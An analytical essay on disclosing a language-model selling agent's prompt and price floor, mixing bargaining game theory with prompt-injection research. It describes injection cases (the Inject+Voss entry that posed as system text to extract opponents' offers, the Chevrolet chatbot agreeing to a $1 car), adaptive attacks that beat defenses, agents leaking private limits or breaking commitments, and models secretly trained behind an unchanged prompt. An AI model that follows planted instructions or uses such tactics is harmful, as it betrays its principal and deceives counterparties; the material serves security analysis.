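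Keeping some of these inputs hidden is normal. Human sellers don't usually reveal what they paid for an item or what other customers have offered. If the agent refuses $65 because someone else has offered $75, the buyer lacks a relevant fact, but the disclosed $60 floor still holds. But if a secret file lowers the floor to $45 for favored customers, the disclosed floor is no longer accurate.

It matters whether the hidden text reports something outside the seller's control, such as a supplier's price, or gives an order that the seller can rewrite at will. A guidance file that the seller fixed before the negotiation also constrains the agent more than one that a manager can edit after seeing the buyer's offer.

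Hidden text that looks like a fact can work as an instruction to the agent. For example, a firm can inflate its recorded cost by buying through its own subsidiary, and a rival offer may come from a seller's friend who has no intention of paying. The buyer can't tell from the agent's replies whether the hidden text is a real fact or a disguised instruction.

A seller could reduce the buyer's uncertainty without revealing any figures by listing the kinds of records the agent reads, naming who can edit them, and stating that none of them can lower the price floor. The buyer would learn much more from this than from the instruction "follow current pricing guidance", but would have to trust that the disclosure was accurate.

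### What full disclosure would cost

A buyer might ask to see everything the agent reads. For the $60 item, that would include the $30 cost, any deadline for clearing the stock and the best rival offer. Sharing these would defeat the purpose of disclosing the floor, because the buyer would see how much the seller could still gain from a lower offer.

Liu estimated how much an agent loses by revealing its principal's limit. A simple rule-based agent bargained with a scripted counterparty and scored an average of 0.70 on a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the principal's limit and 1 is the best result a faithful agent could get. Adding one sentence that stated the limit, without otherwise changing the agent's strategy, reduced its average score to 0.00.

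The size of that fall follows from Liu's design, in which the counterparty always responded to a stated limit by offering exactly that amount and refusing to improve it. Liu notes that current language models often fail to exploit a limit they know, so the usual loss would be smaller. Two small language models also lost about 0.3 on the same scale when Liu added the sentence to their first message. That comparison covers cases where the model reached a deal both with and without the sentence and had not already revealed its limit.

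The seller loses less by disclosing the $60 floor because it is well above the seller's real limit. Against a buyer as tough as Liu's, a seller who reveals the floor still makes $30, while one who reveals the cost and will sell at any price above it makes almost nothing. Some records also contain other people's secrets, such as a rival buyer's offer, which the seller may have no right to share.

Agents sometimes reveal this private information. The models in Liu's study stated their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of episodes, and 16 of the 17 stated it more often than they broke it. When the counterparty used a pretext to ask for the limit or another private fact, the models revealed it in 2% to 56% of cases. A buyer who cannot see the seller's files may therefore learn what is in them by asking the seller's agent.

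### Why a model can mistake text for a command

Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions, the conversation and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, and may follow an outsider's text that looks like an instruction from someone with authority.

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into an ordinary field on a website. Programmers can prevent that attack completely by telling the database which text is a command and which is only data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains that this solution is unavailable for language models because they have no built-in boundary between data and instructions. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which published the article in December 2025.

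Developers label the parts of the context and train models to give the system prompt priority over retrieved text. But these labels are also tokens, and training only makes the model tend to follow them. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special powers for them. A selling agent has the power to agree a price, and the buyer would like to control that power.

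The outsider's text can reach the agent directly, in a message from the counterparty, or indirectly, in something the agent reads while it works. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and web pages among the places where a browsing agent could encounter such text. In one internal test, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

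Ordinary persuasion gives the agent a reason to concede, while an injection is meant to replace its instructions. Liu's results suggest this difference matters. The table pools all 17 models and compares six tactics with a cooperative counterparty in the same situations. A duty breach can be a forbidden deal or the disclosure of private information, and faithful representation means getting the right outcome without a breach.

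| Counterparty's tactic | Change in episodes with a duty breach | Change in faithful representation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | +16 points | −12 points |
| Very low offers and slow concessions | +6 | −7 |
| Pretext for requesting private facts | +4 | −3 |
| False claim that an offer is final | +3 | −9 |
| False urgency | +1 | 0 |
| Invented law or policy | 0 | +1 |

Planted instructions that told the agent either to reveal identity details or to accept an offer had a large effect on breaches, while an invented rule had no measurable effect. Injecting instructions was the strongest tactic on average, but for nine of the models some other tactic had a larger effect.

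Better negotiators were not always more resistant to injection. Gemma-4-26B, which represented its principal most faithfully, followed the planted instruction in 25% of the episodes that contained one, while the much smaller Gemma-4-E2B did so in 5%. The smaller model may have been worse at following instructions of any kind. Liu tested only open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters and turned off or limited their reasoning, so these rates may be much higher than those of the best commercial agents.

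### An injection entry in the MIT competition

In the MIT competition, where every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, one entrant built a bargaining strategy around prompt injection. The entry was called "Inject+Voss", after the negotiation writer Chris Voss. According to MIT Sloan, its agent sent text that looked like a system instruction and got opposing agents to reveal their planned offers, including their best and final one. If an opponent later proposed something worse, the agent asked one of Voss's stock questions to make it reconsider.

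Inject+Voss was among the best entries at claiming value for itself, but Vaccaro and colleagues report that it ranked in the bottom 12th percentile for opponent satisfaction. This lowered its overall position because the competition rewarded both. The agents met only once in each role, so dissatisfied opponents could not refuse further dealings or retaliate.

MIT Sloan observes that the trick would not work the same way on people, who would probably recognize the request as inappropriate. It also worked on agents whose prompts would not have led a reader to expect them to give away their plans. Another entrant, whose prompt earned the most points in the negotiations over several issues, guarded against this by instructing the agent to prepare thoroughly and keep that preparation hidden from the other side.

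Vaccaro and colleagues did not test injection systematically, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o-mini, so one successful entry is weak evidence of how often injection would work today. The entry does show a benefit of disclosure, since anyone who read its prompt would have been warned. But an entrant who had to publish the prompt could have moved the trick into an undisclosed file.

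### The Chevrolet dealer's chatbot

The best-known injection in a sale happened in 2023 at Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer whose website had a chatbot powered by ChatGPT. According to Futurism, it began when a programmer named White noticed the ChatGPT label and asked the chatbot to write code, which it did. White's screenshots spread quickly, and other people came to see what else the chatbot would do.

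One of them, Bakke, got the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to call each answer binding. He then offered $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 622*, the chatbot replied that this was a deal and "a legally binding offer". A report in the database gives a list price of $81,395 for one version of the car and says Chevrolet did not sell cars at the prices people obtained this way.

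Bakke's instructions to the chatbot were in the published conversation, so everyone could see why it had agreed. The dealer did not need to prove that an outsider had steered its agent, and Bakke could hardly claim to have relied on the offer. Text planted in a document that only the seller's agent reads leaves no such public evidence.

### How well defenses hold

Leading models have become much harder to hijack since then. Willison describes a test in which people emailed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. About 6,000 attempts failed. In a simulated marketplace, Microsoft Research found significant vulnerability in smaller models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B, in contrast to frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

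According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in OpenAI's tests. Attacks that arrived through tools or outside content succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol and around 3% of the time against two other versions. Documents hidden from the counterparty may therefore be more dangerous than the messages it can see.

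The 0.05% figure also comes from a favorable test, because an automated attacker called GPT-Red wrote those direct attacks, and OpenAI had used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. A different attacker might do better. Even at a 3.77% success rate, 50 independent attempts would have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts on one agent aren't independent. An agent that resists the first is more likely to resist the rest, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

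Attackers who adapt have repeatedly defeated defenses that looked almost perfect. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but attacks tailored to each one succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defenses that mark off parts of the text or repeat the user's request, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. A seller therefore cannot expect a few protective sentences in the prompt to be enough.

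In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated the exercise on current models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They gave each model 100 tool-use tasks. An automated attacker tried to make the model take one unrelated action and could revise its text after each failure. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the model resisted every attempt.

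| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

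Gemini 4 Argon looked perfectly secure against weaker attackers, but not against one as capable as itself. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the safeguards that normally surround the Gemini models, so a complete product should resist attacks better. They also chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals, so a model's training to avoid harm gave it little protection. The test is therefore more relevant to bargaining, because selling an item for $55 also looks harmless.

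David C, writing for the British agency, says prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and advises against using a language model where the remaining risk would be intolerable. OpenAI also considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. Despite the 6,000 failures, Willison still advises against using such agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage. A seller can avoid some of that damage by having ordinary code block forbidden deals, but Liu points out that this check doesn't stop the agent from revealing secrets in its messages.

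### What disclosure gives an attacker

A hostile buyer who has read "do not sell below $60" knows which rule to make the agent break. If the buyer also knows the model and rehearses on a copy, a seller who watches for repeated suspicious messages will not notice the attempts. The copy would lack the seller's hidden files, though, so a message that worked on it might fail on the real agent.

Kurakin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that extra information helps an attacker. When the attacker could read the model's private reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 61% of tasks instead of 73%, and Gemini 4 Argon in 92% instead of 100%. Disclosing a prompt alone would probably help the attacker less, because a prompt doesn't show how the model is reacting to each attempt.

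Even the vague instruction to follow current pricing guidance helps an attacker, because it reveals which source the agent trusts. If the prompt gives a fixed number instead, the attacker has less to imitate.

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defense works, and Nasr and colleagues do the same. On that view, a floor that holds only while it is secret is not secure. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, since an injection can extract the system prompt, as Kilpatrick Townsend's *Prompt Injection Hacking* warns. Disclosure also removes one motive for attack. Inject+Voss profited by discovering what its opponents would accept. A buyer who already knows the floor has less to discover, but can still gain by getting the agent to go below it.

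### Blaming an injection

Suppose a shopkeeper pays $62 because the seller has promised that nobody will get the item for less than $60. The shopkeeper then learns that a competitor paid $45. The seller apologizes and explains that its agent mistook text planted in a supplier's catalog for an order to clear the stock.

This could be true, or it could be a cover for a secret price list. The shopkeeper has seen neither the catalog nor the list. Random sampling is also possible, though a strong model would rarely break such a clear rule by chance.

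The excuse is more believable the more often injections succeed. Suppose the shopkeeper thinks that one seller in ten is dishonest and that a dishonest seller undercuts the promised floor in half of its sales. If outsiders hijack an honest seller's agent in 2% of sales, the $45 sale makes it about 74% likely that the seller is dishonest. If they hijack it in 20% of sales, the likelihood is about 22%.

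Poor security therefore protects a dishonest seller's reputation, which gives the seller a reason to leave its agent vulnerable. The seller may even plant the hijacking text or have a friend do it. An honest seller can make its promises more credible by using an agent that is hard to hijack, because it can then no longer plausibly blame a hijacking.

Logs could help settle the matter. David C recommends logging enough to detect attacks, possibly including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. But the seller keeps the log and could alter it before showing it to anyone. An unaltered log would also reveal the costs and rival offers that the seller had good reason to hide, so the seller might agree to show it only to a neutral auditor.

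Finding planted text in a genuine log would not prove that it caused the sale. The auditor would have to run the agent many times both with and without the text, then compare how often it accepted $45. A large difference would show that the text could have caused the sale, but not who planted it.

Courts have started to deal with prompt injection. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend cites sanctions that a Brazilian labor court imposed over an injection in May 2026. A court may be able to make a seller hand over records that a customer could never obtain alone, but few customers would sue over a $60 item.

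## When an unreliable commitment still changes the bargain

Disclosing the instruction "do not sell below $60" works if the buyer thinks offering $45 is a worse bet than paying $60, even if the buyer is not certain that the agent would refuse $45. How often the agent can accept less than $60 before the disclosure stops working depends mainly on how much the buyer would lose from a refusal and whether the buyer can make another offer.

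### Tying one's own hands

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explains how a bargainer can gain by giving up options. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. Saying "I won't pay more" achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays over $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, he must choose between selling for $16,000 and losing the sale.

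An agent with a limited mandate can serve the same purpose. Schelling's buyer might be an agent whose board of directors has authorized $16,000 "but not a cent more" and cannot meet again for several months. The limit works because the agent can't exceed it, the board can't change it in time, and the seller knows this. The other side can read a limit in a disclosed system prompt, but can't tell from the prompt whether the agent could exceed that limit or whether anyone could change it in time.

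Schelling thought a bargainer could sometimes escape such commitments. The seller could find the third party and pay a modest sum to cancel the bet. Often neither side knows exactly how strong a commitment is, and a clever opponent can argue that some concession is consistent with it, for example by offering $62 with $5 of shipping included.

A commitment can also be too reliable. If the buyer of the $60 item has disclosed a prompt that forbids paying over $50, two agents that always obey their prompts will miss a trade worth a combined $70 to the two sides. If an agent sometimes broke its prompt, the trade could sometimes go through.

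### Human agents are unpredictable too

A salesperson with orders not to go below $60 may do so anyway because they are tired or like the customer. LessWrong's *Ultimatum Game* summarizes experiments in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. People almost always accept $5, and are more likely to reject an offer the further it falls below that. A human agent may therefore breach a commitment too, and firms have bargained through human agents for centuries.

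Much of this objection is right, and the calculations below apply to people as well. But a salesperson who refused $45 in the morning will recognize the same buyer in the afternoon. A language-model agent with no memory of the first conversation treats the second offer as new, so the buyer gets another chance at the same price. The buyer may also be able to rehearse on a copy of the agent, which nobody can do with a salesperson. Every copy shares the same weaknesses, so a message that works for one buyer will probably work for others.

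Human agents can also lose something by breaking a commitment. Schelling points out that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. A salesperson who sells below the floor may lose a commission or a job, but when a language model does so, only the principal bears the loss.

Copying also helps the seller, who can put an agent through 10,000 trial negotiations before its first real one. An employer can't do this with a new salesperson.

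### How often the floor can fail

Suppose the buyer can make one final offer for an item worth $100 to them. They would gain $40 by paying $60, or $55 by paying $45. If the agent accepts $45 with probability p, offering $45 gains the buyer $55p on average. This beats the certain $40 from offering $60 only if p exceeds 40/55, or about 73%.

The lower the buyer's offer, the less often the agent has to accept it for the offer to be worth trying. An offer just above the seller's cost of $30 would gain the buyer nearly $70, so it is better than paying $60 if the agent accepts it more than 57% of the time. If the agent accepts no offer below $60 that often, the buyer does best to pay $60. A floor that the agent abandoned half the time would therefore earn this seller the same $30 profit as one it never abandoned. With no floor, the buyer would offer slightly over $30, and the seller would accept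 rather than lose the sale.

These figures are for a buyer who knows p, cares only about the average gain and can count on the agent to accept $60. A buyer who dislikes risk would be even less willing to gamble.

A principal might even choose an unpredictable agent. In *Equilibrium opacity in ultimatum‐offer bargaining*, Konrad and Thum let a seller use a delegate whose lowest acceptable price is random, with one possible value above the seller's own and the other equally far below it. In the present example, those values could be $7 and $53, with equal chances. A buyer with one final offer gains $47 for certain by offering $53. Offering $7 gains $93 half the time, or $46.50 on average. The buyer therefore offers $53, and the seller makes $23, even though the agent would have accepted $7 half the time.

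Most negotiations don't end at the first refusal. If a refusal costs nothing and $60 stays available, any p above zero makes $45 worth trying, because the worst result is paying $60 as before. Between these extremes, suppose each refusal ends the talks with probability b, perhaps because the agent breaks them off or another customer buys the item. One try then gains the buyer an extra $15 with probability p, and loses the $40 gain with probability (1 − p)b. It pays when 15p is greater than 40b(1 − p), which is the same as:

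p / (1 − p) > (8/3) b

| Chance that a refusal ends the talks (b) | Breach probability above which trying $45 pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | Any above zero |
| 1% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 100% | 73% |

A smaller discount is worth seeking only if the agent is more likely to accept it. At b = 10%, a buyer who offers $55 risks the same $40 to save only $5, so the agent would have to accept more than 44% of the time. Buyers therefore have the least reason to ask for the small discounts that an agent might most readily accept, unless asking carries no risk.

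A seller whose agent sometimes breaches its floor could therefore have it walk away more often (raise b) instead of breaching less often (lower p). An agent that walked away after one low offer in ten would deter $45 offers as long as its breach probability stayed below 21%. But each walkout costs the seller a $30 profit, and the buyer has to believe in the walkouts as well as the floor.

### Asking again

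If the agent accepts $45 in 5% of tries, the probability that at least one of ten free, independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The average price falls to about $54. With unlimited free tries, the buyer will eventually get the item for $45, after 20 tries on average. Lowering the breach probability to 1% only raises that average to 100.

A small cost per try changes this. If $60 stays available, another try is worthwhile only if it costs less than 15p dollars, or 75 cents when p = 5%. Many people wouldn't start another conversation for that. A buying agent whose tries cost one cent each would continue even against an agent that gave way once in a thousand tries, so the same floor is weaker against automated buyers.

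When a refusal can end the talks, the chance to ask again doesn't change the thresholds in the table. If p and b stay the same after a refusal, the buyer is back in the original position, so another try is worthwhile if the first one was. At b = 10% and p = 24%, the buyer keeps offering $45 until the agent accepts, which happens 76% of the time, or the talks collapse.

Independence means that p is the same in every try and that one refusal gives no information about the next. This assumption is reasonable for fresh conversations with an unchanged agent that carries no memory between them and reads the same files. It is doubtful within one conversation, where earlier refusals may make the agent more or less likely to refuse again.

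The tries are also not independent if the 5% reflects the buyer's uncertainty about which kind of agent the seller has, rather than randomness in the agent's behavior. Suppose one seller in twenty has an agent that always accepts $45 and the others have agents that never do. The buyer's first try still succeeds 5% of the time, but if it fails, the next nine tries with the same agent will fail too.

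### A lottery or an unknown opponent

When both sides know the probability of a breach, an unreliable commitment amounts to a commitment to a lottery. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that a player who can commit first to a randomized strategy, which the other player then sees, does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. But their leader chooses the odds, whereas a seller mostly has to accept the odds that the language model produces.

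Now suppose the buyer doesn't know which agent the seller has. In game theory, a player's type is what it knows about itself that others do not. The buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is soft and accepts $45 in 80% of tries, and a 70% chance that it is firm and never does. The first offer of $45 succeeds 24% of the time, as in the lottery above. But a refusal is now evidence that the agent is firm. It lowers the chance that the agent is soft from 30% to about 8%, and the chance that a second try will succeed to about 6%. At b = 10%, that is too low to justify another try, so the buyer pays $60.

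| Result at b = 10% | Known lottery, 24% on every try | 30% chance of a soft agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sale at $45 | 76% | 24% |
| Sale at $60 | 0% | 68% |
| No sale | 24% | 8% |
| Seller's average profit | $11.40 | $24.10 |

The agents appear equally likely to break their commitment on the first offer, but the average profit is more than twice as high when the buyer is unsure of the agent's type. A seller who publishes a precise breach rate could therefore do worse than one whose buyers only suspect that the agent is unreliable.

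Economists have studied this kind of doubt in bargaining. In Crawford's 1982 model, each side makes a demand before it learns how much it would lose by backing down, so incompatible demands can end in a breakdown that both regret. Ellingsen and Miettinen later examined such breakdowns when even attempting a commitment reduces a side's payoff. In Abreu and Gul's 2000 model, there is a small chance that a bargainer is obstinate and will never accept less than a fixed share, so an ordinary bargainer can gain by imitating the obstinate type for a while.

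Dutta (2024) also derives commitment from the cost of conceding. Bargainers in that model either agree at once or make incompatible demands, hold out and eventually concede. In all these models, a party that backs down has decided to, but a language-model agent may sell at $45 because it sampled one unlikely token. A single breach is therefore weaker evidence that the agent will accept the next offer of $45.

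### When the seller can change the agent in secret

Suppose the seller can edit the agent's pricing file or retrain its model without the buyer's knowledge. The buyer has to consider what the seller would want the agent to do. The seller would rather accept a final offer of $45 and make $15 than make nothing, so the buyer should expect a hidden instruction to accept.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a principal can gain a bargaining advantage from a contract with its agent that the other side cannot see. He compared Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. He showed that a hidden contract adds no new outcomes if everyone knows that some contract would make the agent serve the principal properly, and if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. His result does not carry over to cases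 where these conditions fail.

In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) described situations in which hidden delegation does help. The benefit depends partly on whether the game repeats, how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement, and whether the principal sets the agent's rewards or tells it what to do. A system prompt tells the agent what to do, while reinforcement learning comes closer to setting its rewards.

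Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give an example in which simply hiring an agent sends a signal. A proposer can make a low offer, keeping $5 and giving the responder $1, or a high offer, keeping $1 and giving the responder $5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept $1, so the proposer makes the low offer.

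The responder can instead pay for an agent. A tough contract rewards the agent for refusing low offers and accepting high ones, and a weak contract rewards it for accepting either. The proposer sees the agent but not the contract. A low offer earns the proposer $5 against a weak contract and nothing against a tough one, while a high offer earns $1 either way. The proposer will make the high offer only if the chance of a tough contract is at least 80%. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the proposer should expect a tough contract, because nobody would pay an agent to accept low offers that the responder could accept without one.

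That argument is much weaker for software agents. Sellers use them to save time, and they cost little, so a seller's use of one is no evidence of how tough its instructions are. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the responder can't renegotiate the contract once the game has begun. A seller who can edit a pricing file between two messages violates that assumption.

Hidden instructions may even hurt a seller. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports an experiment with people in which responders got a smaller share when they used a delegate whose arrangement the proposer could not observe. Proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. The seller of the $60 item is in the responder's position whenever a buyer names a price.

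### When the signal itself may be wrong

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied a leader who moves first and a follower who sees the leader's move with a slight chance of error. He found that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first, which may appear to show that any imperfection destroys a commitment.

An example with payoffs from *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) shows why. Two firms each choose how much to produce. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

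| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader produces a normal amount | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice exactly, the leader produces a lot, the follower responds by producing little, and the leader earns 5. This changes if the follower instead gets a report that is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader is producing a lot will dismiss any report to the contrary as an error, so the leader can secretly produce a normal amount and earn 6. The follower therefore can't be certain, and in the only equilibrium without randomization, both firms produce a normal amount. The leader earns 4 and gains nothing from moving first.

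Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on forbidding the players to randomize. When they can randomize, his game also has an equilibrium close to the original one. In the example, the leader produces a lot 99% of the time, and a follower who gets a report of normal output acts on it about half the time. The leader then earns 4.99 on average. Turocy calculated that an equilibrium of this kind exists when the report is right at least 75% of the time.

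People seem to learn to make such commitments with practice. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a similar game for five rounds, with a new opponent each time. When the report of the leader's move was wrong 1% of the time, the number of leaders who committed rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. When it was wrong 10% of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14. Noise made inexperienced leaders less likely to commit, but it did not eliminate the advantage of moving first.

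A buyer who reads a disclosed prompt correctly is still unsure whether the agent will follow it, whereas the follower in Bagwell's model may misread what the leader has done. In the production example, suppose the follower sees the leader's instruction perfectly, but the leader's agent disobeys it 1% of the time. After reading "produce a lot", the follower still does best to produce little, and the leader averages 5.01. The leader keeps its advantage without either firm randomizing, and in this game it would keep it until the agent disobeyed half the time.

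Bagwell's problem returns if the seller can change the agent behind the prompt, because the prompt is then only an imperfect signal of the agent's policy. But a price floor is less vulnerable to his argument than the production example is. In that example, the leader gains by secretly abandoning a commitment that the follower believes in, whereas a seller whose buyer trusts the floor and pays $60 gains nothing by secretly removing it. The seller is tempted to remove it for other buyers, such as one who values the item at $50 and so would not pay $60.

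Checking a commitment can also be too expensive. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay even a small cost to observe the leader's move, the payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the move were hidden. A follower who already feels sure of the move won't pay to look, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to keep the commitment. The result assumes fully rational players, and allowing for ordinary errors of judgment restores the value of commitment. Reading a prompt takes little effort, but testing the agent in several thousand trial negotiations may cost more than the $15 at stake.

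### Programs that read each other

Disclosure is most powerful in program games, where the players' programs can read each other. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player gains by submitting a different program. As Cooper and colleagues recount, Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that such programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

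In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. If both submit the same program, which cooperates only with an identical copy of itself, each gets 2, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 0.

If prompts containing the same rule replace the programs, and each player's model defects by mistake in 5% of the runs where it should cooperate, each player still averages 1.90. A player who openly switches to another prompt can expect about 0 if the other agent nearly always notices the change. Occasional mistakes therefore do little harm. But a player who keeps the prompt and secretly substitutes a model that always defects averages 2.85, because the other agent sees the same text and goes on cooperating. Cooperation breaks down because both players can do this.

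Program equilibrium thus needs text that fixes behavior. Source code does this, apart from any random numbers it uses. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call it a written specification of how a program will behave. They study a program that cooperates only if it can prove, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. No opponent can exploit this program, since whatever it proves is true. A theorem of mathematical logic implies that two copies of it cooperate if the length limit is large enough, though they might seem likely to wait for each other forever.

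This is more robust than checking for identical text, which fails if someone writes the same program slightly differently, but it is hard to apply to a language model. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about networks that learn by trial and error in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, and have language models write each agent's policy as code instead.

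A program can also simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it. Cooper and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. The small probability prevents two such programs from simulating each other endlessly. This also works when the opponent is a neural network, but the simulation requires the whole agent, including its weights and everything it will read, so a prompt alone is not enough.

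### A prompt as a belief about possible opponents

In the partial-transparency model of Duclaux and colleagues, a buyer uses a prompt to form a belief about which agent the seller might have. Suppose a buyer knows that 100 sellers use the following agents.

| Seller's agent | Number of sellers | Accepts $45 |
|---|---|---|
| No floor in the prompt | 60 | Always |
| $60 floor, firm model | 30 | 1% of the time |
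| $60 floor, leaky model | 8 | 20% of the time |
| $60 floor, model secretly trained to take low offers | 2 | Always |

Before seeing a prompt, the buyer expects a randomly chosen agent to accept $45 about 64% of the time. After reading the $60 floor, the buyer rules out the first 60 sellers and lowers that estimate to just under 10%. If each refusal ends the talks 10% of the time, the threshold is 21%, so the estimate has dropped from well above it to well below it. The buyer therefore pays $60 without knowing which of the 40 remaining agents is selling.

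That belief depends on the numbers in the table, which sellers can change. A secretly trained agent still collects $60 from buyers who trust the floor, and it also sells to those who won't go above $45. If five sellers with firm models switched to secretly trained ones, seven of the 40 agents with a floor would always accept $45. The average acceptance rate would rise to 22%, and buyers would start testing every seller who disclosed that prompt, including the honest ones.

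Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this for games in which two players act at the same time. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player chooses. If both players can do this, and neither randomizes over programs, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game without disclosure. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

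Partial information about an opponent can be enough when it tracks the opponent's behavior. Duclaux and colleagues had eight simple programs play the prisoner's dilemma and varied how much information each received about its opponent. A program cooperated if it assigned at least a certain probability, called its caution level, to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. The buyer above follows a similar rule and pays $60 when the chance of a refusal is at least 79%.

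At a caution level of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the programs' information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 50%, the threshold for cooperation was 14%. Programs that required complete certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

These percentages come from eight tiny programs and don't carry over to commercial agents. In one version of the experiment, programs learned only how similar the opponent's code was to that of other programs, and at the 50% caution level they needed even less information, with a threshold of 7%. Similarity was a useful clue there because code determines what those programs do. It is less useful for prompts, since the firm and the secretly trained agents in the table have the same prompt.

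## What it can mean to commit a language-model agent

A seller who says "my agent is committed to a $60 floor" could mean any of five things. The agent may have promised the buyer that it won't go lower. The seller may have frozen only the agent's instructions, or everything that determines the probabilities of its replies. Code may block any sale below $60, whatever the agent writes. Or the seller may owe somebody money if such a sale goes through.

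| What the seller commits | What stays fixed | What can still undo it | What the buyer has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's word | A sentence in the conversation | The agent's next reply | How often this model keeps such promises |
| The instructions | The wording of the prompt | A new model, a hidden file, a random draw | That the agent really runs on this prompt |
| The whole policy | The probability of each reply in each context | A hidden file, a random draw | What ran, and how often it breaches the floor |
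| The action | Which sales the order system accepts | An edit to the code, or a sale by another route | The code, and that every sale passes through it |
| The principal | The cost of a breach | A principal willing to pay that cost | The contract or deposit, and who would notice a breach |

### The agent gives its word

If the agent writes, "I promise I won't sell this for less than $60," the promise becomes part of its context and may make later refusals more likely, but the agent can still accept $55 in its next message. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for announcements that aren't binding and don't directly affect anyone's payoff.

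In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models depart from such announcements. They told each of nine models that it had publicly announced a certain action, showed it what the other players had announced, and asked what it would do in private. Across six games with three to five players, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios on average, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

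The researchers assigned the announcements, and the prompt told each model to maximize its own payout, so these were not quite broken promises. Many of the departures also hurt nobody. In one game, a player who volunteers gets nothing. A player who doesn't volunteer gets $1 if somebody else does and loses $5 if nobody does. When two players have said they will volunteer, one of them can back out and gain $1 at no one's expense. The models took 72.9% of the opportunities that were profitable and harmless, but only 38.4% of those that would have hurt the group.

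If a seller's agent accepts a final offer of $45 that is below its price floor, both sides are better off than they would be with no sale. In that respect, breaking the floor resembles a harmless broken commitment. But it hurts the seller later if other buyers learn that the agent will accept less than its floor.

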